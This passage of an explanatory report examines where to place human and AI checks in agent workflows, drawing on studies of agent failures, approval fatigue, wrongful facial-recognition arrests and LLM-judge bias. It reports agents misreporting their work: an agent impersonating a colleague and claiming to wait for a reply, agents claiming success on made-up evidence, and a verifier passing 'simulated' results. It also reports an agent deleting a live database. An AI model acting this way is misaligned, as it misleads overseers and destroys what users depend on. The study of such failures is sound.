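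Singh and Pawar also planted every error after the first agent, which is the best case for an early check. In real workflows, the analysis and writing agents make mistakes too. For example, an early check might remove 75% of the errors made before it, and an end check might remove 50% of all errors. If all 100 errors in a batch of reports come from the research agent, the early check removes 75 and the end check removes 50. If only 60 do, the early check removes 45 and the end check still removes 50. At these rates, the early check removes more errors only when more than two-thirds of them arise before it.

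The reference answers are another advantage that few offices have, since an office that already had the right figure for every case would not need a research agent. Some facts do have a reference, such as a birth date in a civil register, and a program can easily check those at the first handoff. For other facts, the closest test in the experiment had five models look for errors in the research agent's output without any source. They detected between 51% and 87% of the errors. They did better with percentages, where a change of several points often looked odd, than with amounts of money, where a figure could be wrong by billions and still be plausible. All the planted errors were fairly large, so smaller ones would probably be harder to detect.

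The experiment shows that an error can be much easier to correct before other agents build on it, but it doesn't show how many errors in ordinary work start early enough for this to matter.

### Where errors start when agents fail

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a failed run by an agent in a simulated software company. The agent was supposed to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was, then download it and start a server. Instead, it changed the name on its own chat account to "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

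The study covers 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems from two public collections, most of them attempts to answer research questions. Claude, an AI model, read each trace and recorded the earliest fault whose effects reached the final failure. Nobody has yet checked how well its records agree with those of human annotators.

These faults entered early, at a median of 18% of the way through the run. In 68 runs (72%), the trace contained evidence against the error before the failure. Agents acted on it in only seven of those runs. In 41, an agent received the evidence but never mentioned it, and in 19, an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One verifying agent noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the results as verified.

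An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs. Agents responded to trouble in 34 runs, usually by retrying or making a new plan, but no response removed the false belief, bad plan or wrong data that caused the failure. The new plan typically changed the next action but kept the belief behind it.

The method partly explains two of these results. Recording the earliest relevant fault favours early positions. Human annotators had already marked a "decisive" step in 88 of the runs, and Claude placed the start of the fault earlier than that step in 37 of them. The two positions were within one step of each other in 52 of the 88. The sample also contains only failed runs. If an agent had fully removed a fault in time, the run might have succeeded and never entered the study, so the finding that no response worked is weak evidence of how often agents recover.

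The collections also contained a failure that no agent had caused. In 25 of 58 runs of one system, the model provider's content filter stopped the coordinating agent, and the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. Human labelers blamed a different agent in 21 of these runs. A simple text search found the pattern, so this finding doesn't depend on Claude's judgment. A list of the stages in an agent workflow should include the software that connects the agents.

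### Errors that stay hidden and errors that agents fix

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study that also includes successful runs. It covers 1,794 runs by agents doing programming tasks through the command line, of which 1,184 failed. A model drafted the labels, and human annotators reviewed the traces and settled every label. The agents used seven models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, which are well behind today's best.

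The median failed run had 27 steps. In half of the failed runs, the agent had made its decisive error by step 7. By about step 12, half of the failed runs had passed the point after which the agent never recovered. The first visible sign of trouble typically came at about step 16. In one run, the agent tried to enter a project folder at step 2. The command failed without an error message, and the agent built an entire website in the wrong place. The mistake became apparent at step 23, when the agent tried to save its work to the project.

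An early check has to recognise such an error before there is much evidence of it. Zhao and colleagues tested this by giving another model, acting as a monitor, the first part of a run and asking whether the run had already passed the point of no recovery. The monitor recognised 18.2% of the runs that had passed that point when it was given only the name of the task, and 28.8% when it was also given the requirements. It flagged fewer than one in ten failures before they became unrecoverable. Its warnings were usually right, so the main problem was missed errors.

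By contrast, automatic tests of the finished work identified all 1,184 failures, but only because the researchers defined failure as not passing those tests. Still, where an office can test the result itself, a late check may be far more reliable than an early one. Reading the agent's own account of the result is a poor substitute for testing, because in 26% of failed runs the agent claimed success based on made-up evidence, usually after it had passed the point of no recovery.

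A late test may come after the damage is done, though, and it doesn't show where to restart the work. Going back to the earliest error isn't always best either. In *Repairs for Whom?* (2026), Liao and Liang found that the most useful step to repair depends on which model continues the run.

Many early errors need no outside correction. In 71% of successful runs, the agent recovered from at least one error. Successful and failed runs contained visible error signals about equally often (74% and 72%), but agents responded to a signal before it was too late in 92% of the successful runs and 37% of the failed ones. A check that interrupts an agent at every early mistake would therefore often stop it over errors it was about to fix.

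### Does one mistake make the next more likely?

Even a small, constant error rate can ruin a long task. If an agent gets each step right with probability *p* and never corrects a mistake, the chance that it completes *t* steps without error is *p*ᵗ. At 99% accuracy per step, that chance falls to 50% after 69 steps. At 99.9%, it falls to 50% after 693 steps.

The calculation is too optimistic if early mistakes also lower the accuracy of later steps. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, call this *self-conditioning*. A language model continues the text it is given, so a history full of mistakes may lead it to make more.

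Researchers used a simple task to test how a model's earlier errors affect its later accuracy. They gave the model a list of words, each with a number, then named one word at a time and had the model add its number to a running total. They rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong. As that share rose, accuracy at the hundredth turn fell. They scored each turn only on whether the model added the new number correctly, so an earlier wrong total did not automatically make later turns wrong. Larger models handled long histories better, but errors in the history still reduced their accuracy.

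The effect disappeared in versions of Qwen3 that reason before answering. Their accuracy stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues noticed that the reasoning didn't refer back to those answers, which may explain the result. Deleting old turns from the history helped models that don't reason first, but telling models to recheck their earlier answers gave mixed results.

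Nobody appears to have published this test for the leading models of late 2026. Those models usually reason before they answer, so they may well be less prone to self-conditioning than the models that showed it. But the running-total task gave the model everything it needed to work out each step from scratch, whereas an agent that receives only another model's summary can't work from the original.

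Sinha and colleagues also read descriptions of failures in more realistic tasks and judged that 20% to 48% of them, depending on the task, resembled self-conditioning. In these cases, an agent kept repeating an earlier mistake or planned around it. The judgment was subjective, and such failures could have other causes.

An error can also persist without making new errors more likely. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, asked a small Qwen3 model, with reasoning turned off, to process and number a long series of records. Partway through, Serval added 10 to one of the numbers in the model's history. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number. When Serval put a reminder of the correct count before every later record, the model returned to the right number within one or two steps in all 20 runs.

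The reminder worked because it was exact, but other additions caused errors. When Serval inserted irrelevant text before each record, the model lost count in all 20 runs, although it had never done so without the text. A list of the record codes it had already seen, meant to help with a different part of the task, had the same effect. An office that adds warnings or notes to an agent's instructions should therefore test whether they cause new errors. Larger models may be much less sensitive to such additions, but few offices will know without testing.

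An office could test its workflow for self-conditioning by copying a finished trace up to some point, replacing one correct output with a wrong one, and having the agent continue several times from both the original and the altered copy. It would then count the later errors in each, leaving out those that follow directly from the planted one. If the altered copy still leads to more errors, correcting a mistake early also helps prevent errors that don't follow directly from it.

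### People who check an agent's trace

A person could in principle find the silent command failure or the estimated figure by reading the trace. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people do this, with 12 participants each. The participants used Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web and shows its plan, actions and screenshots.

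In the first study, one task was to work out how much a family of four would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of those six participants noticed the estimate, and none of the three got the correct answer. Participants found the trace long and repetitive, and many looked mainly at the final result.

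The second study compared three shorter displays of finished tasks. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a text summary linked its claims to screenshots, and a checklist set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognised this 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the text summary and 65% with the checklist. Each display came with different tasks, which may explain part of the difference.

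Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A sensible plan can still contain a wrong price, which a flowchart shows less clearly than the plan itself. But participants felt lost when a display separated the evidence from the steps that had produced it.

For the third study, the researchers built a new display around the requirements and assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it (Hedges' *g* = −0.65, a measure similar to Cohen's *d*), but their accuracy hardly changed (0.18). When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right (0.85). With only 12 participants, the study could have missed a moderate improvement in accuracy. Even so, the rise in confidence suggests that offices can be misled if they judge a review screen by how quickly staff finish or how sure they feel. Offices could test whether staff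 actually catch more errors by giving them traces with seeded errors.

### Approving an agent's requests

A person can approve each action before the agent takes it, instead of reading a trace afterwards. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, was designed to ask permission before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says the repeated requests lead to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported that users approve 97% of these requests. Earlier that year, the newsletter Resilient Cyber gave Anthropic's figure as 93%.

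A high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless. If 999 commands in 1,000 are safe, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of all commands. To learn whether reviewers are paying attention, someone has to count how many of the dangerous commands they stop.

In such a test by Anthropic, people stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), according to a summary by the software vendor Hyrax. They stopped about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), and its rate did not fall over time. Anthropic used these results to justify making automatic approval the default in its own product, and the figures don't include how often the classifier blocked safe commands. Still, the gap is very large, and if people and the classifier made unrelated mistakes, adding human review to the classifier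 would raise the catch rate only from 89% to about 90.5%.

New users let Claude Code run without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, and the share rises with experience, according to The Decoder. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, versus 5% for new users, Resilient Cyber reports. Rather than approve each action, they seem to watch the work and intervene when something looks wrong.

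That works only if there is time to step in. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyses 695 reported incidents. In one, a programming agent deleted a company's live database and its backups in about nine seconds. A check on an action like that has to come before the command runs, and it must not depend on someone who has already approved fifty requests that day.

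People seem to pay more attention to plans. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, according to Hyrax. Some of those rejections probably reflect a change of mind or a preference for another method, so 39% is not the rate at which users catch errors. Still, a plan arrives once, before the work begins, and the user can compare it with what they wanted. But it can't reveal mistakes that arise later. The agent that built a website in the wrong folder could have started with a good plan.

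## Making a check independent of the work it checks

Even a careful check can fail if the output it reviews has shaped it. Several wrongful arrests after facial recognition searches happened this way. A Tennessee grandmother spent six months in detention over North Dakota bank thefts she had not committed, and in September 2026 she was suing for $10 million, according to ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026).

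Facial recognition software converts a face into a numerical template and lists the candidates with the most similar templates in a database, which may hold millions of arrest and driving-licence photos. If the offender is not in the database, everyone on the list is innocent but looks like the offender. Police often place one candidate's photo among five "fillers", photos of people they know to be innocent, and ask a witness to pick out the offender.

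### The arrest of Robert Dillon

ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026) gives Robert Dillon's side of the case. In November 2023, a man tried to persuade a girl under twelve to leave a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, with him. Dillon lives in Fort Myers, more than 300 miles away. An officer photographed the surveillance footage on a computer screen, and a sergeant in another agency ran images from the case through facial recognition software and reported a "93% match" with Dillon. That figure measured the similarity between two face templates, not the probability that Dillon was the man.

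Police then showed six photos, including Dillon's, to the restaurant's manager, who had been busy that night but remembered the man as a regular customer. The manager picked Dillon and wrote that she was 100% sure. The warrant application cited both the match and the manager's choice, and a judge signed it. Police arrested Dillon in August 2024. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports that he was later cleared.

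The line-up was a poor test of the match. The software had picked Dillon from a database of about 38 million images because his face resembled the one in the footage, and police had then picked the fillers because they resembled Dillon. So of the six, he probably looked most like the man the manager remembered, even if he had never been to the restaurant.

Police also had evidence that a false face match could not have distorted. The manager had described a regular customer, and Dillon lived hundreds of miles away. Licence plate readers had not recorded either of his vehicles in the county on the days around the incident. He had told the investigating officer by telephone that he had a scar from his hairline to his nose. None of this proves that he was elsewhere, since he could have come in another car. The complaint alleges that the officer left all of this evidence out of the warrant application.

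The ACLU of Florida counts 15 known wrongful arrests in the United States after false matches, and in more than half of them a witness had picked the lookalike from a line-up. The count can't show how often line-ups fail, because there may be no arrest to count when a witness rejects a false match.

### What a shared error does to the second check

Suppose police follow up 100 matches, of which 50 are right, and witnesses pick out the real offender 70% of the time. That gives 35 correct identifications. The number of mistaken identifications depends on how often witnesses pick the innocent suspect in the other 50 line-ups.

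If the innocent suspect looks no more like the offender than the fillers do, a witness who always picks someone will choose the suspect one time in six. That adds about eight false identifications, so 81% of the people identified are guilty. If the innocent suspect looks more like the offender than any filler does, and witnesses choose the suspect 60% of the time, there are 30 false identifications and only 54% of the people identified are guilty. The matches alone were right 50% of the time, so in this case the line-up has added little, although police now seem to have two pieces of evidence.

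The same reasoning applies to any two checks:

share of errors that escape = share the first check misses × share of those that the second check also misses

Suppose two checks each miss 20 of 100 errors. If their mistakes are unrelated, the second check misses a fifth of the 20 errors that reach it, so four escape. If both tend to miss the same errors, the second might miss 14 of the 20. Testing each check separately would not reveal this overlap, because each would still catch 80% of errors. To detect it, an office has to give both checks the same planted errors and count how many get past both.

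In November 2026, a federal judge in Kentucky let a wrongful-arrest suit proceed against a detective accused of relying solely on a facial recognition match. The judge ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests based only on an uncorroborated AI conclusion, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026).

A line-up makes such a case harder to win because it looks like corroboration. In Detroit, a search returned 73 candidates, an investigator narrowed them down to Porcha Woodruff, and the victim of a carjacking picked Woodruff's photo from a line-up. Michigan Public (2025) reported that a judge called Woodruff's arrest troubling but dismissed her suit in August 2025. The judge found that her lawyer had not shown that the officer lacked probable cause, the legal grounds for an arrest.

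By then, Detroit's police had changed their rules to settle another man's lawsuit. The *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2024), which supported Woodruff, quotes the new policy. Officers may not seek a warrant based only on a match and a line-up. They also need "additional independent reliable evidence". A supervisor must also confirm that independent evidence points to the suspect before a witness sees the photos. An equivalent rule in the benefits office would stop caseworkers from counting agreement between a summary and a draft as confirmation.

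### Judging before seeing the output

A benefits office may have no evidence comparable to the licence plate records, but it can control when a caseworker sees the AI's output. The caseworker could first record a decision based on the file, then read the AI's summary or recommendation and decide whether to change that decision. If the software keeps both decisions, the office can also see how often the output led to a change.

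In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues compared two ways of ordering the work. Seventy American physicians diagnosed written cases with a customised version of GPT-4, now an old model. In the AI-first group, physicians could see the system's analysis before giving their own answers. In the AI-second group, they answered first, then pasted the case and their answers into the system, and could revise their answers after reading its analysis. In both groups, the system could also compare the physician's answers with its own and comment on the differences.

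| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians without AI | 75% |
| AI-second | 82% |
| AI-first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The two orders differed by 3 points (confidence interval about −2 to 8), which could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that would most affect a patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (confidence interval 1.1 to 16). The 75% baseline comes from the AI-second group's answers before they consulted the system, so part of that group's improvement might come from a second attempt at each case.

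The trial favours showing the AI's output first, but it doesn't show that this order is safe when the AI is wrong. The system was usually right, so physicians who followed it closely would usually have scored well. Nobody planted errors, and the results don't separate cases by whether the system was right. An invented example shows what an average can hide:

| | Right decisions when the AI is right | Right decisions when the AI is wrong | Overall, if the AI is right 90% of the time | Overall, if the AI is right 70% of the time |
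|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-first | 95% | 20% | 87.5% | 72.5% |
| AI-second | 90% | 50% | 86% | 78% |

With a system that is right 90% of the time, AI-first produces 1.5 percentage points more correct decisions than AI-second, even though people catch only a fifth of the system's errors under AI-first and half under AI-second. AI-second does better once the system's accuracy falls below about 86%. It could also be the better choice above that level if the errors that get through are much more harmful than the ones the AI prevents. To choose between the orders, an office needs to measure separately how much right and wrong outputs influence people's decisions.

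The AI-second order also failed to keep the two opinions independent. The system had instructions to analyse the case before considering the physician's answers, but it received both in the same message. Everett and colleagues checked 29 cases from each group. The system's analysis included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it had received the physician's answers, and all three of a comparable physician's diagnoses in 3% when it had not. For recommended next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%.

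A physician in the AI-second group might therefore have read the system's analysis as an independent opinion when it was repeating their own. This fault may have made the AI-second order look worse than it needs to be. A fairer test would run the system on the case alone, store its answer and show it to the physician only after the physician had answered. Withholding information from a model is much more reliable than instructing the model to ignore it.

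Even when people judge first, later advice can mislead them. The physicians' scores for diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of the AI-second cases after they consulted the system, but fell in 8%. An office that uses this order should compare its records of both decisions to find and examine the changes for the worse.

### Controlling what the reviewer sees, and when

Forensic laboratories have a related method called *sequential unmasking*. An examiner studies the crime-scene evidence and records its features before seeing the suspect's sample. Other information follows only if the examiner needs it. The examiner can still revise an earlier finding, but the record shows what changed and what the examiner had just learned.

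A 2004 fingerprint error shows why the order matters. The FBI wrongly identified Brandon Mayfield, an Oregon lawyer, as the source of a fingerprint linked to the Madrid train bombings. A computer search had listed him among people with similar prints, much as facial recognition did with Dillon. The US Justice Department's inspector general later found that, after noticing real similarities, examiners had started to see details in the blurred Madrid print that were present only in Mayfield's. Another examiner verified the match knowing that a colleague had already declared one.

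In sequential unmasking, a fingerprint examiner writes down what a blurred print shows before seeing the suspect's print, so they can't quietly add details later to make the two match. This doesn't help when two people's prints are very similar. Research has shown that background information can change forensic examiners' conclusions, but it is less clear how many errors sequential unmasking prevents in working laboratories.

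The benefits office could use the method for single facts. The software would show Adler's birth certificate to the caseworker, who would type in the birth date before seeing the date in the summary. A caseworker who had not just read 1968 would be more likely to read the faint digit as a 5 or mark it as unreadable.

The remedy for the second problem in the Mayfield case is *blind second reading*, in which another person examines the same material without knowing the first person's conclusion. Many European breast screening programmes have two radiologists read each mammogram, though in some the second can see what the first decided. When blind readers disagree, a third person or a discussion has to settle the case, so the office needs to budget for that work too.

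Blind readers can still make the same mistake if they work from the same poor material. Suppose 500 of the office's 10,000 files have faint birth certificates. The software misreads 40% of the faint certificates and 1% of the others, a total of 295. A clerk who never sees the software's reading misreads 30% of the faint certificates and 0.2% of the others, or about 1.7% of all files. The software and the clerk both misread about 60 of the same certificates, nearly all of them faint, compared with about five if their mistakes were unrelated.

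If the clerk and the software read the same wrong date, comparing their answers won't reveal the error. A third reader of the same scan would have the same trouble. The office could instead look up the date in a civil register or ask the applicant, because a faint scan affects neither. It should also let the clerk answer "unreadable", since a forced guess can make an unreadable date look confirmed.

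*Placing the source beside the claim* takes less work. The summary would show an image of the certificate next to the date, so the caseworker could compare them without opening the archive. In the small experiments on agent traces, people recognised wrong answers more often with a summary linked to screenshots than with a flowchart, though the two displays were used for different tasks. Even with the source alongside, the caseworker still sees the claim first and may look only for support. A link from the summary's income figure to the April payslip would be accurate but would not reveal the employer's letter in the same file. For facts that decide a case, hiding the claim until the caseworker has looked at the source makes more sense.

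### Warnings about an output's reliability

An office can also show the output first, with a warning about how far to trust it. In the trial with 72 physicians and ChatGPT-5.1, those who also saw reliability information, including a colour-coded rating for each recommendation, scored 7.6 points higher than the others.

These cues carried more information than a label such as "Early Draft" that appears on every output. The ratings differed from one recommendation to the next, so a physician with limited time could concentrate on the doubtful ones.

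The ratings came from three other language models, so their value depended on whether those models made the same mistakes as ChatGPT. The trial may have overstated that value because the researchers planted the errors in ChatGPT's recommendations, so the other models had no particular reason to share them. When ChatGPT makes a mistake of its own, another model with similar training might make it too and rate the recommendation as reliable. The physician would then see a wrong diagnosis with a reassuring colour beside it, and might examine it less closely than if there were no rating. A hospital should test such ratings on the system's real errors and count how many receive a good rating.

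### When the reviewer is another AI model

Many organisations now have one AI model review another's work. Researchers usually judge these reviews by how much they improve the original answers, which can be misleading. *Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model* (Zhang and Shrestha, 2026) reports that when Qwen3-8B reviewed Llama-3.1-8B's answers to mathematics problems, accuracy rose by 33 points. But the review looked effective only because Qwen3-8B was better at mathematics. When it answered the problems by itself, it scored 6.4 points higher than the reviewed answers.

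The study tested 48 pairs of models on questions in mathematics, general knowledge, programming and reasoning. Each model in a pair reviewed the other, which gives 96 combinations. The reviewer saw the question, the other model's full answer and a note that the answer might be wrong, and then gave a final answer. The final answers were clearly better than the stronger model's answers alone in only nine of the 96 combinations, and clearly worse than the answers before review in 23.

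One problem was to count the whole numbers below 1,000 that have exactly three divisors. These are the squares of the prime numbers up to 31, so there are 11. Llama left 31 off its list of primes and answered 10. Qwen3-8B answered 11 when working alone. As a reviewer, it correctly worked out that the primes could go up to 31, but then repeated the list without 31 and answered 10.

Reviewers often abandoned a right answer after reading another model's wrong one. On questions that the reviewer got right when working alone and the other model got wrong, stronger reviewers gave the right answer only 40% of the time after reading the wrong one, and weaker reviewers only 17%. Reviewers that saw their own right answers again kept more than 90% of them, so reviewing a second time was not the cause.

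Zhang and Shrestha also tried telling the reviewer to commit to its own answer before judging the other model's, but this did not help. In mathematics, the reviewer often skipped the step. Unlike a person who answers before seeing someone else's work, the reviewer received the other model's answer in the same prompt, so anything it wrote "first" could still depend on it. The physicians' system had the same weakness.

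Choosing between independent answers worked better. Each model answered the question alone, and a small statistical program picked the answer more likely to be right, using signs such as each model's confidence and whether the answers agreed. This was 4.2 points more accurate than having the stronger model review the weaker one, and 2.7 points more accurate than having the weaker review the stronger. It also cost less, because the second model didn't have to read the first one's full answer.

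The gain over using the stronger model alone was only 1.2 points, for nearly twice the cost. The potential gain was larger, since on average the weaker model was right and the stronger one wrong on 7.5% of all questions, but it was hard to tell which answer to trust. The program had learned to do this from questions with known answers, which an office would have to collect from audited cases. A simpler rule, which took whichever answer had the higher confidence score, did 3.7 points worse than the stronger model alone.

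These results come from freely downloadable models with up to 72 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), well below the leading models of late 2026. Nearly all the tests ran without extended reasoning. When the researchers switched it on for Qwen3-8B in two mathematics tests, the reviewed answers were still about 3 points less accurate than the reviewer's own answers, although the model seemed to follow only the stronger partner's mistakes. The study cites one comparison of commercial systems on programming tasks. Review by Anthropic's Claude raised the score of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, from 71.6% to 89.7%, but Claude alone scored 91.4%.

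The reviewers in these tests also had no information that the first model lacked. A reviewing model that can open the birth certificate, run a program's tests or search a register has something to check the answer against. The study is a reason to be wary of the cheapest design, in which a second model reads the first one's answer and judges whether it looks right.

### Earlier scores and labels

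A reviewing model can be influenced by an answer without seeing all of it. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models score 20 texts from 0 to 5, where 4 or more counted as acceptable. Some prompts described the text as a revision and gave a score for an earlier attempt. The researchers chose that score at random from values below 4 and kept the text itself the same.

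Seven of the eight models gave lower average scores when they saw the earlier score. Claude Sonnet 4.5's average fell by 0.7 points, and the share of texts it accepted fell by 22 percentage points. GPT-4.1's average fell by 0.4 points and its acceptance rate by 14 percentage points. One small Llama model showed no clear effect.

On one task that the researchers examined closely, GPT-4.1 responded in much the same way whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9, so the fall may be a response to being told that an earlier version had done badly rather than a simple pull towards a number. That response could even be reasonable if the earlier score were genuine. But an organisation that pays for a second judgment wants an independent assessment of the text, and a score that partly repeats the first can't provide one.

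A second experiment used 441 real decisions from a system that checks whether companies' message campaigns comply with the rules. People had established the right labels. An older model had got 222 of the cases wrong, and GPT-4.1 reviewed them.

| GPT-4.1's review of the 222 wrong labels | Corrected |
|---|---|
| Without seeing the earlier label | 21.6% |
| With the earlier wrong label in the prompt | 11.3% |

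Hiding the label roughly doubled the catch rate, though it stayed low. For the other 219 cases, which the older model had labelled correctly, the researchers put a false label in the prompt. GPT-4.1 had been right on 167 of these without a label, and it switched to the false label in 17 of those 167.

Telling the model to disregard earlier scores and labels had mixed results. In the 219 cases with false labels, the instruction removed the average loss of accuracy. In the 222 cases with genuine mistakes, the label still reduced the share the model corrected, from 29.7% to 22.5%. On a text-scoring task, the instruction did not reduce the effect, and asking the model to reason step by step made it larger. Kapetanovic and colleagues recommend leaving out earlier scores that the judge doesn't need. In most systems this means deleting a line from the prompt, which is easier than testing whether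 a warning works for each model and task.

A supervisor is unlikely to detect the influence by reading the model's explanation. In *The Silent Judge*, two models compared pairs of answers that carried irrelevant labels, such as "Expert" or "Human" for the source and 1950 or 2025 for the date. The labels changed the verdicts, but the models' explanations almost never mentioned them and discussed the quality of the content instead. A supervisor reading such an explanation would find a plausible reason for the verdict but no sign that a label had affected it.

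### Mistakes that models share

Two models that never see each other's answers can still make the same mistake, because they may have learned from similar data. Zahraei, Wang and colleagues found in *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge* that when models judged how persuasive arguments were, they favoured claims that matched the beliefs instilled in training. A bare assertion of such a belief scored higher than a well-made argument against it, even when the models were told to judge only the rhetoric. A second judge with the same beliefs will tend to confirm the first judge's verdict.

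Several studies have measured how much models' errors overlap. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between two models' errors, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The study cites typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Those figures come from earlier research on different questions, but the gap is large. The gap remained when the researchers removed questions whose answers the models might have seen in training.

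*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong. Using a second model from another company therefore doesn't guarantee an independent check. The study also found that more accurate models tended to share more of their errors. As models improve, they make fewer mistakes, but another good model may be less likely to catch the ones that remain.

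Majority voting corrects fewer errors when models make the same mistakes. If 15 models were each right 70% of the time and their errors were unrelated, a majority vote would be right about 95% of the time. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models, and their majority vote was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model scored 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, so the vote often confirmed a shared mistake.

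Yet all 15 models were wrong together on only 1.6% of the questions, so they disagreed on nearly every question the vote got wrong. An office could use these disagreements to decide which cases a person should examine, without letting the vote settle any of them. It might not need 15 models, but it would have to test how many errors a smaller group misses and how many correct cases that group sends for review.

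In the benefits office, a second model would read the birth certificate without receiving the summary, and a simple program would compare the two dates. If they differed, a caseworker would look at the certificate before seeing either date. The two models might still agree on 1968 if both misread the same faint digit. So even when the models agree, the office should send every barely legible certificate to a caseworker or check its date against another record.

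## Deciding where to spend review time

Sending every barely legible certificate to a caseworker takes hours that the office could spend on refused applications or finished letters. To compare these uses of time, the office can estimate how much harm each check prevents per hour:

value per hour = errors present × catch rate × (harm avoided per error − repair cost per error) ÷ hours

The errors present are those that reach the check and would otherwise affect the outcome. Harm and repair cost have to be in the same unit. Money works, but an office that can't put a price on a missed rent payment can use the harm from a typical wrong letter as its unit and count other errors as multiples of it. If a check turns some right answers into wrong ones, the office should subtract the harm those errors cause.

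An estimate of a check's value holds only for the checks already in place. Adding a check leaves fewer errors for the others to find, so the office has to recalculate their values before choosing another to add.

### Three possible checks in the benefits office

Suppose an audit finds that 400 of the month's 10,000 summaries contain an error that affects the outcome. Of these, 80 lead to wrongful refusals, and the other 320 end up in letters. The sorting system wrongly refuses another 40 people whose summaries are correct, for a total of 120 wrongful refusals. The drafting system adds 160 errors.

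The office has put the original file on the caseworkers' screens, so they now catch some of the summary errors when they sign. The office counts a wrongful refusal as five ordinary errors and ignores repair costs for now.

| Check | Hours a month | Errors caught | Harm prevented, in ordinary errors | Value per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 summaries, 3 minutes each | 500 | 75% of summary errors: 240 in letters and 60 wrongful refusals | 540 | 1.08 |
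| All 2,000 refusals, 6 minutes each | 200 | 80% of wrongful refusals: 96 | 480 | 2.4 |
| All 8,000 letters at signing, 6 minutes each | 800 | 40% of summary errors and 70% of drafting errors: 128 and 112 | 240 | 0.3 |

Each row shows what the check would achieve if it were the only one. Checking refusals is worth the most per hour, although it catches the fewest errors.

Once the office checks refusals, only 16 of the 80 wrongful refusals caused by summaries still escape. A summary check would then prevent 12 wrongful refusals instead of 60, and its value would fall to 300 ordinary errors, or 0.6 per hour. That is still twice the hourly value of checking letters at signing, but only because a summary check takes three minutes. If it took six minutes, the two checks would have the same hourly value, and if it took any longer, the office should spend its next hours checking letters at signing.

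If the office adds the summary check too, only 80 summary errors reach the letters, and the value of the signing check falls to 0.18 per hour. Together, the two earlier checks take 700 hours and prevent as much harm as 780 ordinary errors would cause, compared with 240 for the 800 hours the office now spends at signing.

The law or the office's own rules may require a person to approve each letter, in which case the office has to keep the signing check. Caseworkers would then catch some of the summary errors at signing, so the summary check would add only 0.41 per hour.

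Counting a wrongful refusal as five ordinary errors is a moral judgment, so the office should check whether a different number would change where it spends review time. Ruth Adler's wrong letter costs her $150 a month. A wrongful refusal would cost her the full $400, or 2.7 times as much, before counting the risk that she loses her home. In this example, checking refusals has the highest value per hour as long as a wrongful refusal counts as more than about 1.3 ordinary errors, so people who disagree about the exact number can still agree to check refusals first.

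The number of wrongful refusals is also uncertain. The office's sample was compatible with about 80 to 185 a month, which would put the value of checking refusals between 1.6 and 3.7 per hour. Checking refusals ranks first at either end of that range.

The value of the summary check is less certain because it may fail on the same faint certificates as the refusal check. The calculation assumes that the summary check catches 75% of the summary errors that the refusal check misses. If it caught none, its value would fall from 0.6 to 0.48 per hour.

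Choosing checks by value per hour can also mislead an office that has to run each check on every case or not at all. With a budget of 500 hours, it would check the refusals, prevent 480 units of harm and have 300 hours left, too few to check all the summaries. Spending the whole budget on summaries would prevent 540 units. An office that is able to check only some of the summaries should check all the refusals and 60% of the summaries, which prevents about 660 units.

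### Inspection on factory lines

Factories have the same problem. A faulty part costs more once workers have built it into something else, but inspecting every part at every station is expensive. In *Allocation of Screening Inspection Effort* (1964), Lindsay and Bishop worked out mathematically where to inspect, and what share of items to inspect at each point, to minimize the total cost of inspection and scrapped parts. The cheapest plan was always to inspect either every item at a given point or none, because if all the items look alike and one is worth the cost of inspecting, so is the next.

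That leaves far fewer plans to compare. Lindsay and Bishop searched them with dynamic programming, which splits a large problem into one decision per stage and reuses solutions to the smaller problems.

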